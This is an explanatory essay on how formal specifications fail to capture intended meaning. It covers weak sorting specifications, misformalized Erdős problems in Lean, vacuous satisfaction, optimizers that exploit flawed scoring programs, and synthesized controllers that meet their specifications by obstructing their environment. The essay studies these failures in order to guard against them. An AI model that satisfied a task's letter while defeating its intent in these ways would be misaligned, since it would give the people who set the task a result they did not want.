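# Gaps between formal specifications and intended meaning in machine-solved tasks

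## What a formal specification says and where meaning can be lost

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, which outputs count as correct and under which assumptions. Engineers write specifications for programs, chips and network protocols, and mathematicians write them when they state a theorem in a form that software can check. Because the rules are exact, a machine can check an output against the specification, and increasingly a machine produces the output too. Neither machine has access to the intended meaning, which is what the person who set the task wanted. A specification's fidelity is how well it matches that meaning. When fidelity is poor, the person can get the wrong result even if the solver and the checker both work without error.

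People accept that risk because a proof covers every input the specification admits, while testing tries only some of them. Proofs have taken a lot of labour, however. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, recalls that seL4, a small operating-system core, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. He expects AI systems to make such proofs far less laborious, and the main difficulty to become specifying the properties people care about. He still counts this as progress, since a specification takes far less work than a proof. The size of the gain depends on how many errors formal checking removes and how many it only moves elsewhere.

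### What it means to satisfy a specification

Specifications of programs usually have two parts. The precondition, P, describes the inputs on which the program has to work. The postcondition, Q, relates each input to the acceptable outputs. A program f satisfies the specification when

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)).$$

If an input violates P, the program may do anything. For theorems, the formal statement serves as the specification and the output is a proof of it.

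When a checker accepts an output, it establishes only that the output meets the statement as written, provided the assumptions hold. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) treats correctness as always relative to a specification. It also separates verification, which compares a design with its stated requirements, from validation, which compares the formal requirements with what people had in mind. Software is good at verification, but validation is harder to automate because what people intended exists only in ordinary prose and in their heads.

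### A worked example: sorting

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, but specifies only that no element of the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns the empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns [], and a checker correctly accepts it. A program that always returns [7] also passes.

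The specification can be repaired by also requiring that the output be a permutation of the input, as *Loop invariants* (2012) does in its contract for sorting. A permutation has the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. The input [3, 1, 2] has six permutations, and only [1, 2, 3] is ascending. A program that always returns the empty list now fails on every input except the empty list. A program that returns its input unchanged meets the new condition but usually fails the requirement of ascending order.

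For whole numbers, requiring the output to be sorted and a permutation of the input leaves exactly one correct output per input, since the smallest element has to come first, the smallest of the rest second, and so on. *DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two programs that verify against it return different outputs for the same valid input, and strong if no such pair exists. Sortedness alone is weak, because a real sort and a program that always returns an empty list both satisfy it, and adding the permutation condition makes the specification strong.

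Without the words "the same number of times", "exactly the input elements" could mean in ordinary English only that whatever occurs in one list occurs in the other, and a program could then turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and pass. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) notes that this looser reading is equivalent to a permutation when the input has no repeated elements. *Week 9*, a chapter of course notes on specifications, wrongly says in its prose that returning the empty list would satisfy the permutation condition on its own, though the formal definition a few lines later is correct.

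The two conditions don't limit running time or memory use. A program that tries every ordering until it finds an ascending one satisfies both, but 20 distinct numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, which would take 77 years to try in full at a billion per second. The conditions also leave open the order of equal elements, which makes no difference for whole numbers but does for records. If a program sorts purchases by date, two from the same day can come out in either order. Keeping them in their original sequence is called stability, and *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) states it separately from permutation. If some selection of the elements is already in order in the input, sorting must leave that selection in the same sequence. Purchases from one day are already in order by date, so they must keep their original sequence.

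### Proof assistants, model checkers and solvers

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which people or programs write formal statements together with their proofs. A small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each finished proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's kernel only checks proofs in their fully spelled-out form, so bugs in the software that helps to find a proof can't make a false theorem pass. This depends on the kernel being correct, and in July 2026 the point releases *Lean 4.32.1* and *Lean 4.32.2* each fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. The manual's guide to *Validating a Lean Proof* also treats the meaning of a statement as a separate question from whether its proof is valid. It lists human error in the theorem statement as a remaining risk even after its strictest procedure, which can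 replay the proof in a second, independently written checker.

A model checker tests a property on every reachable state of a model. Baier and Katoen give an example in which three processes share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, one subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and one resets x to 0 when it equals 200. If x starts between 0 and 200, it can still fall to −1, even though each process tests x before changing it. When x is 200, the subtracting process can test x and pass, but before it subtracts, the resetting process can set x to 0, so the subtraction produces −1. A model checker returns this sequence as a counterexample. If it searches every state and finds no counterexample, the property holds of the model, but the real system may behave differently. For example, if the model treats testing and subtracting as a single step, x never leaves the range, and the checker would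 miss this error in a system where they are separate steps.

An automated solver searches for values that make a formula true, or establishes that none exist. Verification tools use solvers to search for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. According to Stainless' *Tutorial*, this verifier for Scala programs gives either a proof that covers all executions or, where the specification is wrong, an input on which it fails. An optimizer also takes an objective, and returns the best-scoring output that satisfies the constraints. Solvers can also write programs. *Proof-Based Synthesis of Sorting Algorithms Using Multisets in Theorema* (2019) starts only from the statement that every list X has a counterpart V with the same elements, counted with repetition, in ascending order, and derives sorting programs from the attempt to prove it. One derivation first tries the empty list as V. The same-elements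 condition allows that answer only when X is also empty, so the search continues. Without that condition, the empty list would have been a valid answer for every X.

### From intention to output

Between what a person wants and what a machine returns there are several steps, and a different kind of error can enter at each.

1. Intention. It can be incomplete before anyone writes a word. A shop that wants its orders sorted by date may have no view on two orders from the same day until the wrong one ships first.

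2. Informal wording. Ordinary language is ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, takes the request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The answer is [1, 2, 3, 4] if one copy of each number should stay, and [1, 3, 4] if repeated numbers should go entirely. Formalizing forces a choice, and here it does remove errors: Baier and Katoen report that when engineers formalized the requirements for part of a telephone-network protocol, 55% of the original informal requirements proved inconsistent.

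3. Formal statement. The notation brings its own mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of code generation with proofs in Lean, used the language model Claude to classify the faults in 80 flawed reference specifications. It put 48 of them down to pitfalls of writing Lean. In 15 problems the specification had "and" where it needed "if … then", and 12 had errors of operator precedence. The "and" slip is easy to underrate. "If the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element" is a reasonable demand, while "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element" is false for an empty list whatever the program does.

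4. Definitions. A statement uses names whose content lives elsewhere. The system in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) translates Python programs into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and its evaluation included mutants, programs with deliberate bugs. One mutant returned a number one higher than the maximum of a list. The specification required the result to equal the maximum, but the system had written its own definition of "maximum" by copying the mutant's loop, bug included. The faulty program passed.

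5. Assumptions about the surroundings. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a proof about a program to hold in practice: specification, tools, libraries, operating system and hardware. For the kernel whose cost Kleppmann cites, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The list can shrink. The compiler, which turns source code into machine code, no longer belongs on it for some processor types, because a tool now verifies the compiler's output. The surroundings matter in practice, since the bugs that MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* describes lie in unverified code, tools and specifications, with none known in the verified parts.

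6. Checked output. The checker may have a fault, or nobody may have run it properly. Someone may also read too much into its verdict. The developers of seL4 themselves warn that users may expect behaviour from the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

The checker tests only whether the output satisfies the formal statement, so it cannot detect a mistake made before that statement existed.

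### Four ways a specification can be wrong

A specification is too weak when it accepts outputs that its author would reject. For example, a sorting specification that requires only sorted output accepts the empty list for any input. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong, which GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require every common element to appear in the result, so the empty list satisfies it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which evaluates how well language models turn programming problems into formal specifications, has a subtler case. The task called for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a check that the two numbers are not both even, which accepts the pair (3, 6).

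A specification is too strong when it rejects outputs that its author would accept. A mild example is requiring a stable sort when the author doesn't care about the order of ties. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an elaborate output condition for one problem that ruled out correct solutions, while Opus 4.6 handled the same problem with a simpler condition. Leaving out a precondition also makes a specification stronger, because the program must then handle more inputs. For a problem about finding a point that nearly all of a set of rectangles share, two models left out the promise that such a point exists, so a program would have to find one even where there is none.

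A specification can also contradict itself. If "ascending" is written with < instead of ≤ and the permutation condition is kept, no output is correct for [2, 2], so no program can satisfy the specification. If the precondition P contradicts itself, however, no input satisfies it, and the implication holds for every program. *KaPilot* (2026), on generating specifications for Rust code, gives the simplest example, a precondition that is just the word "false". Verification then succeeds but shows nothing about the program. This is an instance of vacuous satisfaction, where a specification holds for a trivial reason.

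Finally, a specification can be consistent and suitably strong but describe the wrong thing. If the numbers are stored as text and compared alphabetically, "10" comes before "9", and the checker accepts a list that is sorted as strings but may be out of order as numbers. *Neuro-Formal Verification* reports two similar cases, in which Python lists that could hold fractional numbers were translated into Dafny sequences of integers. The resulting theorems were valid, but the buggy Python programs failed on fractional input.

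People are more likely to notice some of these errors than others. When a postcondition is too strong or impossible, correct solutions fail, and someone eventually investigates. A weak postcondition, an impossible precondition or a wrong subject produces a success message, so most errors that survive a formal check are probably of these three kinds.

A human programmer asked to sort a list will not return an empty one, even if the specification requires only that the output be in order, because the programmer already knows most of what the specification leaves out. A machine solver given only the formal task has no instructions that distinguish the intended output from others that satisfy the specification, so it may get wrong anything the specification omits.

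## Turning a mathematical problem into a formal statement

A formal statement of an open conjecture is harder to check than the specification of a sorting program, because nobody knows yet whether the conjecture is true. Someone who specifies a sorting program knows what a sorted list looks like and can try the specification on a few examples. If a machine solver finds a proof of the formal statement, it may have settled the conjecture, or it may only have found a mistake in the statement.

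A misformalization is a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of these mistakes in a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open research problems, which Google DeepMind and outside mathematicians maintain. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations in the collection. Other people now rely on these statements. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem, the accompanying Lean proof used the collection's statement with only technical changes, so anyone who relies on that proof also relies on the person who wrote the statement to have captured the problem correctly.

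Turning a problem into a formal statement takes roughly five steps: settling the informal wording, making its unstated conventions explicit, choosing definitions, writing the statement in Lean, and checking the result against the source. The author often has to return to an early step after reaching a late one.

### Settling the informal wording

Problems change as people repeat them. Problem 918 in an online catalogue of Paul Erdős's open questions is about colouring infinite graphs. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. In an infinite graph this number can be infinite. The smallest infinite size is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, and the next two are ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. The problem is whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ points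 and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ points has chromatic number at most ℵ₀.

Erdős and András Hajnal's 1968 version of the problem required certain subgraphs to have chromatic number "at most" ℵ₀. Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper, and an internal draft of the Lean statement required each of those subgraphs to have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀.

With "equal to", the answer is no. Suppose such a graph exists, pick any ℵ₁ of its points, and colour them with ℵ₀ colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Since ℵ₁ is a larger infinity than ℵ₀, some colour must cover ℵ₁ points. These points form a subgraph with no edges, so it needs only one colour, which contradicts the requirement of exactly ℵ₀.

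AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, found a trivial solution to this version. Commenters on the catalogue's website found one for a looser reading of "subgraph" that also allows deleting edges. Once "at most" is restored, a subgraph that needs only one colour is no longer a problem, and the two readings become equivalent because deleting edges never increases the number of colours needed. The formalizer could have avoided these problems by checking the 1968 paper, but the later wording gave no obvious reason to do so.

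### Making silent conventions explicit

Mathematicians leave out conditions that any colleague would assume. Problem 58 on Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. An earlier Lean version made this claim for every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1 both sets can be {1}, since 1^0.49 is 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. This counterexample disproves the formal statement but doesn't answer Green's question, which is implicitly about large N. The corrected version makes the claim only "for all sufficiently large N", meaning from some threshold onwards.

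Erdős problem 978 took more rounds. It concerns a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients that does not factor into simpler ones, and k is its degree, the highest power of n that occurs in it. A number is m-power-free if no m-th power greater than 1 divides it, so 12 is cube-free but 24, a multiple of 2³, is not. The original question was whether f(n) is (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n. Taken literally, it has an easy answer. Consider

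$$f(n) = n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4) + 8,$$

which has degree 5 and does not factor. Five consecutive whole numbers always multiply to a multiple of 120, and so of 8, which makes f(n) a multiple of 2³ for every n. Not one of its values is cube-free.

Number theorists routinely exclude such polynomials. Heath-Brown (2011), in *Powerfree Values of Polynomials*, calls it "obviously necessary" that for each prime p there is at least one n for which the relevant power of p does not divide f(n). Erdős (1953), in *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials*, stated the condition explicitly for the related question about (k−1)-th powers. There it can fail only when the degree k is a power of 2, so for those degrees he assumed that at least one value f(n) is not divisible by $2^{k-1}$. He also assumed that the leading coefficient is positive. For (k−2)-th powers, the divisibility condition can fail in other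 degrees too, such as the 5 above.

Several attempts to formalize the problem led to a new informal wording with three added hypotheses: k is greater than 3, k is not a power of 2, and for every prime p some value f(n) is not divisible by $p^{k-2}$. The Lean statement changed more slowly. In March 2026, its documentation page, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, still allowed degree k = 3. In that case k−2 is 1, so the only integers that qualify are those not divisible by any prime, 1 and −1. A cubic polynomial takes those values at most six times, so even n³ + 2 refutes the statement.

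By May, Google DeepMind's page required a degree above 3 that is not a power of 2, and a positive leading coefficient. But it excluded only polynomials whose values all share a (k−1)-th power as a factor, while the revised wording uses k−2. The degree-5 polynomial above was not excluded, because its value at 0 is 8, which is not a multiple of 2⁴. The theorem, which gave the answer as "True", was therefore false as written.

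The informal wording may also have become too narrow. With the condition on $p^{k-2}$ in place, it no longer needs to exclude powers of 2 to avoid trivial failures. That exclusion removes degree 4, and Heath-Brown singles out square-free values of degree-4 polynomials as the most interesting open case. The Lean page has a separate question about one such polynomial, n⁴ + 2.

### Choosing definitions

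Most notions in a Lean statement come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, or from definitions that the author adds. Either can differ slightly from the textbook notion of the same name.

One statement in the collection involved polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Its formal definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was vacuously true. The corrected definition requires the coefficients to be odd only up to the degree.

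Another definition, meant to pick out groups of polynomial growth, failed only at n = 0. A group's growth function usually counts the elements you can reach by multiplying at most n generators, and the definition required this count to be at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. At n = 0 you reach only the identity element, so the count is 1, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. If d is 0, the bound is constant, and only finite groups satisfy it. The definition therefore excluded every infinite group, even the integers under addition, whose count is just 2n + 1. The fix was to require the bound only for n > 0.

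An author formalizing Erdős problem 274, which is about splitting a group into non-overlapping pieces, reused Mathlib's general definition of a partition. Applied to subgroups, that definition requires only that the pieces together generate the group, whereas the problem requires every element to lie in some piece. For example, in the group of pairs of integers, the pairs (x, 0) form one subgroup and the pairs (0, y) another. They overlap only at (0, 0), and every pair is a sum of one from each, but (1, 1) belongs to neither.

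Lean's numbers cause the same kind of trouble, and more often than exotic objects do, because nearly every problem contains numbers. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined, so the library's designers picked convenient values for those cases.

| Expression | Usual reading | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| "every natural number n" | often starts at 1 | starts at 0 |
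| 3 − 5, as natural numbers | −2, or not allowed | 0 |
| 1 / 2, as natural numbers | one half, or not allowed | 0 |
| 1 / 0, as real numbers | undefined | 0 |

In Lean, 0 − 1 = 0 for natural numbers and 1/0 = 0 for real numbers. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, but they make some harmless-looking formulas false and some impossible-looking ones true. For natural numbers, (n − 1) + 1 = n fails at n = 0, where the left side is 1. The claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is true, with x = 0 as the witness. If an open problem asks for a number with certain properties and the formula contains a division, a solver may be able to satisfy the formula by making the denominator zero. The usual remedies are to add the condition that the denominator isn't zero, to start at n = 1, or to do the subtraction in the integers.

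Sometimes the type is unclear. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example 1/2·2 = ?, where the solver fills in the right-hand side. By default, Lean decides what kind of number the equation is about only after reading both sides. The equation therefore holds if the solver enters the natural number 0, which makes it about natural numbers, or the fraction 1, which makes it about fractions. The project avoids this ambiguity by fixing the answer's type in advance.

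### Writing the statement and reading it back

Erdős problem 1054 concerns the function f(n), the smallest whole number m whose first few divisors, in ascending order, add up to n. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives the example f(9) = 15. The divisors of 15 are 1, 3, 5 and 15, their running sums are 1, 4, 9 and 24, and no smaller number has 9 as a running sum.

No such m exists for n = 2 or n = 5. The sum of the first two divisors is 1 plus a prime, which can't equal 2 or 5 because 1 and 4 aren't prime, and three or more divisors add up to at least 6. *Erdős Problem #1054* (2026), a compilation of proofs from the catalogue's forum, records a proof that these are the only two exceptions. A formal definition has to account for them, and the OEIS entry assigns them the value 0. That choice is harmless here because two values can't affect a question about what happens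 as n grows.

One of the questions is whether the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite, in other words whether f(n) exceeds every fixed multiple of n for some n. The Lean statement had a closing parenthesis in the wrong place. The author had written the expression on the left and meant the one on the right:

$$\limsup_{n}\,\bigl(f(n)/n = \infty\bigr) \qquad\qquad \Bigl(\limsup_{n}\, f(n)/n\Bigr) = \infty$$

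Lean accepted the left-hand version because the expression was well formed. Lean can also take the limit superior of a sequence of truth values, which is true when infinitely many of them are true. The statement therefore meant that f(n)/n is infinite for infinitely many n. A ratio of two whole numbers is never infinite, so a solver could have answered the "open problem" in the negative immediately.

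Misplaced quantifiers cause a related kind of error. Erdős problem 944 is about whether graphs with certain properties exist. The earlier Lean version required such a graph to exist on every set of points, including a set with a single point. In the corrected version, it is enough for the graph to exist on some set of points. Another formalization left out a hypothesis that was in the source, which made the statement disprovable. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, which made the theorem weaker than the problem, but the proof that Boris Alexeev obtained with the prover Aristotle happened not to use it.

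Some problems ask for a value, such as the smallest number with property P. In the *Formal Conjectures* format, the solver supplies both the number and a proof that it is correct. Lean can check the proof but not whether the answer is informative. For example, a solver could restate the question by answering "the smallest number with property P" and prove that answer correct. *Formal Conjectures* leaves it to mathematicians, or to AI systems that can reason about the mathematics, to judge whether an answer is informative.

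Reading back means translating the Lean text into ordinary language, as literally as possible, and comparing the result with the source. Trying the smallest cases also catches most of the errors above. They appear at N = 1 in Green's problem, at n = 0 in the growth definition, at degree 3 in the March version of problem 978, and for a one-point set in problem 944. Catching the errors in problem 918 and the May version of 978 takes substantial mathematics, which is one reason the project requires every contribution to pass a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant field. Reviewers also have AlphaProof try to prove or disprove submissions, and maintainers encourage authors to prove small test lemmas about any new definition.

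### Levels and types of misformalization

The project sorts its corrected cases into three levels by how much the formalizer is at fault. At the translation level, the informal text was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version got it wrong. At the underspecified level, the text was accurate but lacked detail. At the source level, the text was not what its author intended. The order also reflects how hard the errors are to fix for someone who knows Lean well but isn't an expert in the field. The levels are divided into six types of error.

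| Level | Type | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parsed the notation differently from how the author meant it (problem 1054) | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | The author missed how Lean represents a number, operation or object (odd coefficients, growth at 0) | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | Wrong quantifier or connective, or a hypothesis dropped (problem 944) | 140 |
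| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relied on knowledge that experts share (Green's problem 58) | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it (problem 918) | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contained a mathematical error (Erdős problem 728) | 1 |

Translation introduced 252 of the 291 errors (87%). The other 39 were already in the informal text, where mathematicians had overlooked them. These source errors matter more, because correcting them improves the literature, while correcting a translation error leaves the mathematics unchanged. The catalogue's maintainer now regularly adjusts the wording of Erdős problems in response to what the formalizers find.

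Notation errors make up only 3% of the list. Operator precedence errors alone were about five times as common among the flawed code specifications in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. Expert review before a statement enters the collection may explain part of the difference, but the two projects also cover different material and count errors differently.

The boundaries between types of error are not sharp. For Erdős problem 128, the catalogue had "subgraph" where the problem makes sense only for induced subgraphs, which keep all the edges between the chosen points. The DeepMind project files this under implicit conventions, but notes that it could equally be a reporting error, since Erdős's 1993 paper has "induced". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in Lean test sets, uses a single category for source problems that are ambiguous, ill-posed, impossible to formalize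 or false as stated. That category also includes cases where the Lean version states an answer that contradicts the source's own solution, which the DeepMind project would presumably count as translation errors. The share of errors of each type therefore can't be compared directly between the two works.

### How many statements are wrong

The 291 corrections do not give an error rate. One problem can need several, as 128 did, and the 7,559 statements in the collection include more than 2,000 test statements, nearly all with proofs. Measuring the rate would require checking every statement in a fixed set.

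The project drew its evaluation set of 100 statements at random from everything in the collection not labelled open: 50 solved research problems, 34 test statements, 9 basic facts about new definitions and 7 textbook problems. After releasing the set, the team combined the corrections made since then with manual and language-model checks, and found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were unprovable as stated, so no system can score above 96. Three were weaker than intended, and the team judged that at most two of these allowed a trivial shortcut.

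The team concludes that the errors hardly affect its results, in which the best system, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean tools, proved 68 of the 100 statements. That seems right for the ranking of systems, but an error rate of 14 in 100 is more worrying for a mathematician who wants to know whether a particular proof settles a particular theorem. The figure is also a lower bound, since it counts only the errors the checks found. With a sample of this size, the share that such checks would find across all the eligible statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Much of the sample is easy material, and if all 14 errors were among the 50 research problems, the rate there would be 28%.

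Formal statements of easier mathematics can also have a high error rate. ProofNet, a benchmark for autoformalization (the automatic translation of mathematical text into formal language), pairs 371 undergraduate exercises with reference statements in Lean. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined the published Lean 4 versions, which others had ported from an older version of Lean with minimal changes, and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%.

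They first read all the statements themselves. Then they ran an automated prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on the statements and checked whether any of the proofs it found exploited a flaw they had missed. Finally, they searched by machine for counterexamples and for hypotheses that contradict one another. They went through this cycle three times.

These checks catch different errors. A prover is good at exposing statements that have become too easy, and a counterexample exposes a false statement. Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem vacuously true. If a statement is true and takes real work to prove but differs slightly from the intended problem, only a reader is likely to notice.

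Some automatic scoring methods compare a system's translation with the reference statement, so when the reference is wrong, a correct translation fails to match it. Poiroux and colleagues warn that this can severely bias results. Their corrected version changes only the reference statements, so scores from human graders who worked from the original English remain valid.

These numbers count only the errors that someone found, and the methods used detect some kinds of error more readily than others. When a prover settles a supposedly hard problem in a few minutes, people look more closely at the statement. But if a mistake turns one hard open problem into another, the prover fails just as it would on the correct version, and nobody is alerted to the mistake. In *Formal Conjectures*, the first runs on a separate set of 100 open statements solved none of them. Since then, 17 have turned out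 to be solved, 13 of them with a formal proof, and 3 because mathematicians had settled them earlier without the formalizers knowing. The other 83 still have no finished proof that a person could inspect for signs of a faulty statement.

The risk of an incorrect formal statement probably also depends on the kind of problem. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on conjectures about integer sequences, rates the risk for these conjectures as relatively low because they usually involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, whereas other fields rely on long chains of library definitions. That is plausible, although problem 1054 involves only divisors and addition and was still formalized incorrectly. The error rate for hard open problems that need such chains is unknown.

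## Stating constraints for automated design and search

A conjecture has one answer, but a design task usually has many acceptable ones, and the person who sets it wants a good one. An engineer may want a bracket that is light but strong, or a controller that answers every request. The formal specification of such a task often has three parts. An objective ranks the candidates, hard constraints exclude some of them, and a simulator or scoring program computes the numbers that both depend on. An optimizer then looks for a design x that solves

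$$\max_x\; s(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_1(x)\le 0,\;\dots,\;c_k(x)\le 0,$$

where s is the score and each c is a constraint. As with the sorting program, whatever the author leaves out of both has no effect on the result.

A faulty specification often does no harm when the search is weak. Suppose one candidate in a million gets a very high score because of a flaw in the scoring program. A random search of 1,000 candidates has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. After 10 million candidates, the chance is above 99.99%, and the optimizer returns that candidate because it has the highest score. Real optimizers tend to find such candidates sooner because they keep the best candidates and vary them.

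In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. A language model writes variants of programs, a scoring program supplied by the user rates them, and the best become the basis for the next round. In the usual setup, each program is itself a search procedure with a time budget of, for example, 100 seconds, so a single call to the language model can lead to millions of candidates.

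Automated searches often express constraints as penalties. One problem given to AlphaEvolve asks for a large set A of whole numbers up to N in which ab + 1 is divisible by a square greater than 1 for all a and b in A. The score was the size of A divided by N, minus the number of pairs that violate this condition. Since the first term is at most 1, a single violation makes the score zero or less, so every positive score belongs to a valid set. The study mistakenly describes the penalty as counting the pairs that satisfy the condition, but the program presumably counted the violating pairs, because AlphaEvolve found the best known construction.

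### A controller that defeats its own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, a tool builds a controller from a logical specification. The controller and its environment (users, other components, the physical world) take turns acting, forever. The specification usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the controller meets these guarantees", and the tool looks for a controller that makes this implication true whatever the environment does.

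Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give a small example, an arbiter that grants a client's requests. The guarantee is that a grant comes one step after every request. There are two assumptions: requests never stop coming for good, and after a request the client does not ask again before it has a grant. With r for "request" and g for "grant", the specification is

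$$\bigl(\mathsf{GF}\,r \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg r \,\mathsf{W}\, g))\bigr) \;\rightarrow\; \mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,g).$$

G means "at every step", F "at some step from now on", and X "at the next step". The part with W means "no request until a grant comes, if one ever does".

Suppose a controller never grants anything. If the client never asks, or asks once and then waits, it breaks the assumption that requests keep coming. If it asks again, it breaks the other assumption. The left side of the implication is therefore false in every possible run, which makes the implication true, and the tool may return this controller as correct. This resembles vacuous satisfaction, except that here the left side could have been true and the controller prevents it.

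In this toy case the designer could delete the assumptions, because a controller that grants at every step meets the guarantee against any client. This fix fails when the guarantee can't be met without the assumptions. In another example from the same paper, two clients each need a grant in the same step as their request, and the controller must never grant both at once. No controller can do this if both clients make requests in the same step, so the designer assumes that they never do. If they do it once, the assumption is false for the whole run, and the controller may ignore every later request without violating the specification.

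Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

### Repairs and what they cost

GR(1), a restricted class of specifications for which synthesis is much faster than for temporal logic in general, offers a partial repair. A safety property, such as "no second request before a grant", fails at a definite step, whereas a liveness property, such as "a grant comes eventually", does not, because the grant might still come. Under the usual reading of GR(1), the controller has to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The arbiter that never grants now loses, since it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, when the client may have done nothing wrong. But if the designer relaxes the guarantee to "every request gets a grant eventually", it no longer fails at any definite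 step, and the arbiter can again win by never granting.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes the same behaviour in a tool called slugs. The paper's example is a maze with two rows of three cells, where the only way between the rows is through the middle column. A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. A moving obstacle shares the maze, and the designer assumes that it keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells, which means it can't block the middle forever. Under the controller that slugs produced, the robot waits until the obstacle has gone up, then moves into the lower left cell and stays there. The obstacle can no longer revisit that cell, so the assumption fails, and the specification is satisfied even though the robot doesn't keep visiting its own two cells.

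They fix this by requiring a non-conflicting controller: after any finite stretch of a run, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its liveness assumptions. Parking in the lower left cell violates this requirement, and so does never granting a request. The designer can't add the requirement to the specification as a clause, because such formulas describe single runs and the requirement is about which continuations remain possible. The algorithm itself has to change. The new one refines sets of states in four nested loops, where the standard one uses three. It works only for GR(1) specifications, and its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. Some specifications that used to have a controller will now have none, which seems useful because the designer learns that the only way to satisfy them was to obstruct the environment.

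*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) uses flight stabilization as its motivating example. A stabilizer adds small forces to the pilot's and can guarantee a smooth flight only on the assumption that the pilot's inputs are well behaved. Those inputs depend on the forces the pilot feels, so a stabilizer could meet its specification by provoking the pilot into violating the assumption. The paper ranks controllers by how well they cooperate with their environment, which here is the pilot. At the top, the controller enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees by itself. Further down, it meets the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold and always leaves the environment a way to meet the assumptions. Lower still, it can enforce neither but allows some runs in which both hold. Of 128 possible combinations of such requirements, 14 are distinct and non-trivial.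 The synthesis procedure picks the highest level available and moves up if the environment's behaviour allows it.

Cooperative synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the specification in the worst case. Ordinary synthesis from full temporal logic has the same worst case, so cooperation adds little to the running time in theory, but the method is slower than GR(1) synthesis. The designer also accepts somebody else's ranking, in which guarantees count for more than assumptions.

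According to the 2014 paper, a controller synthesized together with its environment, so that the two cooperate, is certain to work only with exactly that environment. This approach may seem simpler, but it doesn't help if another team builds the other components or changes them later.

A designer can also check the assumptions by swapping the roles and testing whether the environment can meet them whatever the controller does. If it can, no controller can satisfy the specification by violating them. The arbiter's assumptions don't pass this test, because a client can't keep making requests if grants never come. Bloem and colleagues consider the test rather strict, and reasonable assumptions about two interdependent parts will often fail it. Brenguier (2016) points out in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* that assumptions written by hand can be needlessly strong, which makes the resulting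 controllers less general and less robust. He gives an algorithm for finding the weakest assumptions that the environment can itself ensure.

### Evolved hardware

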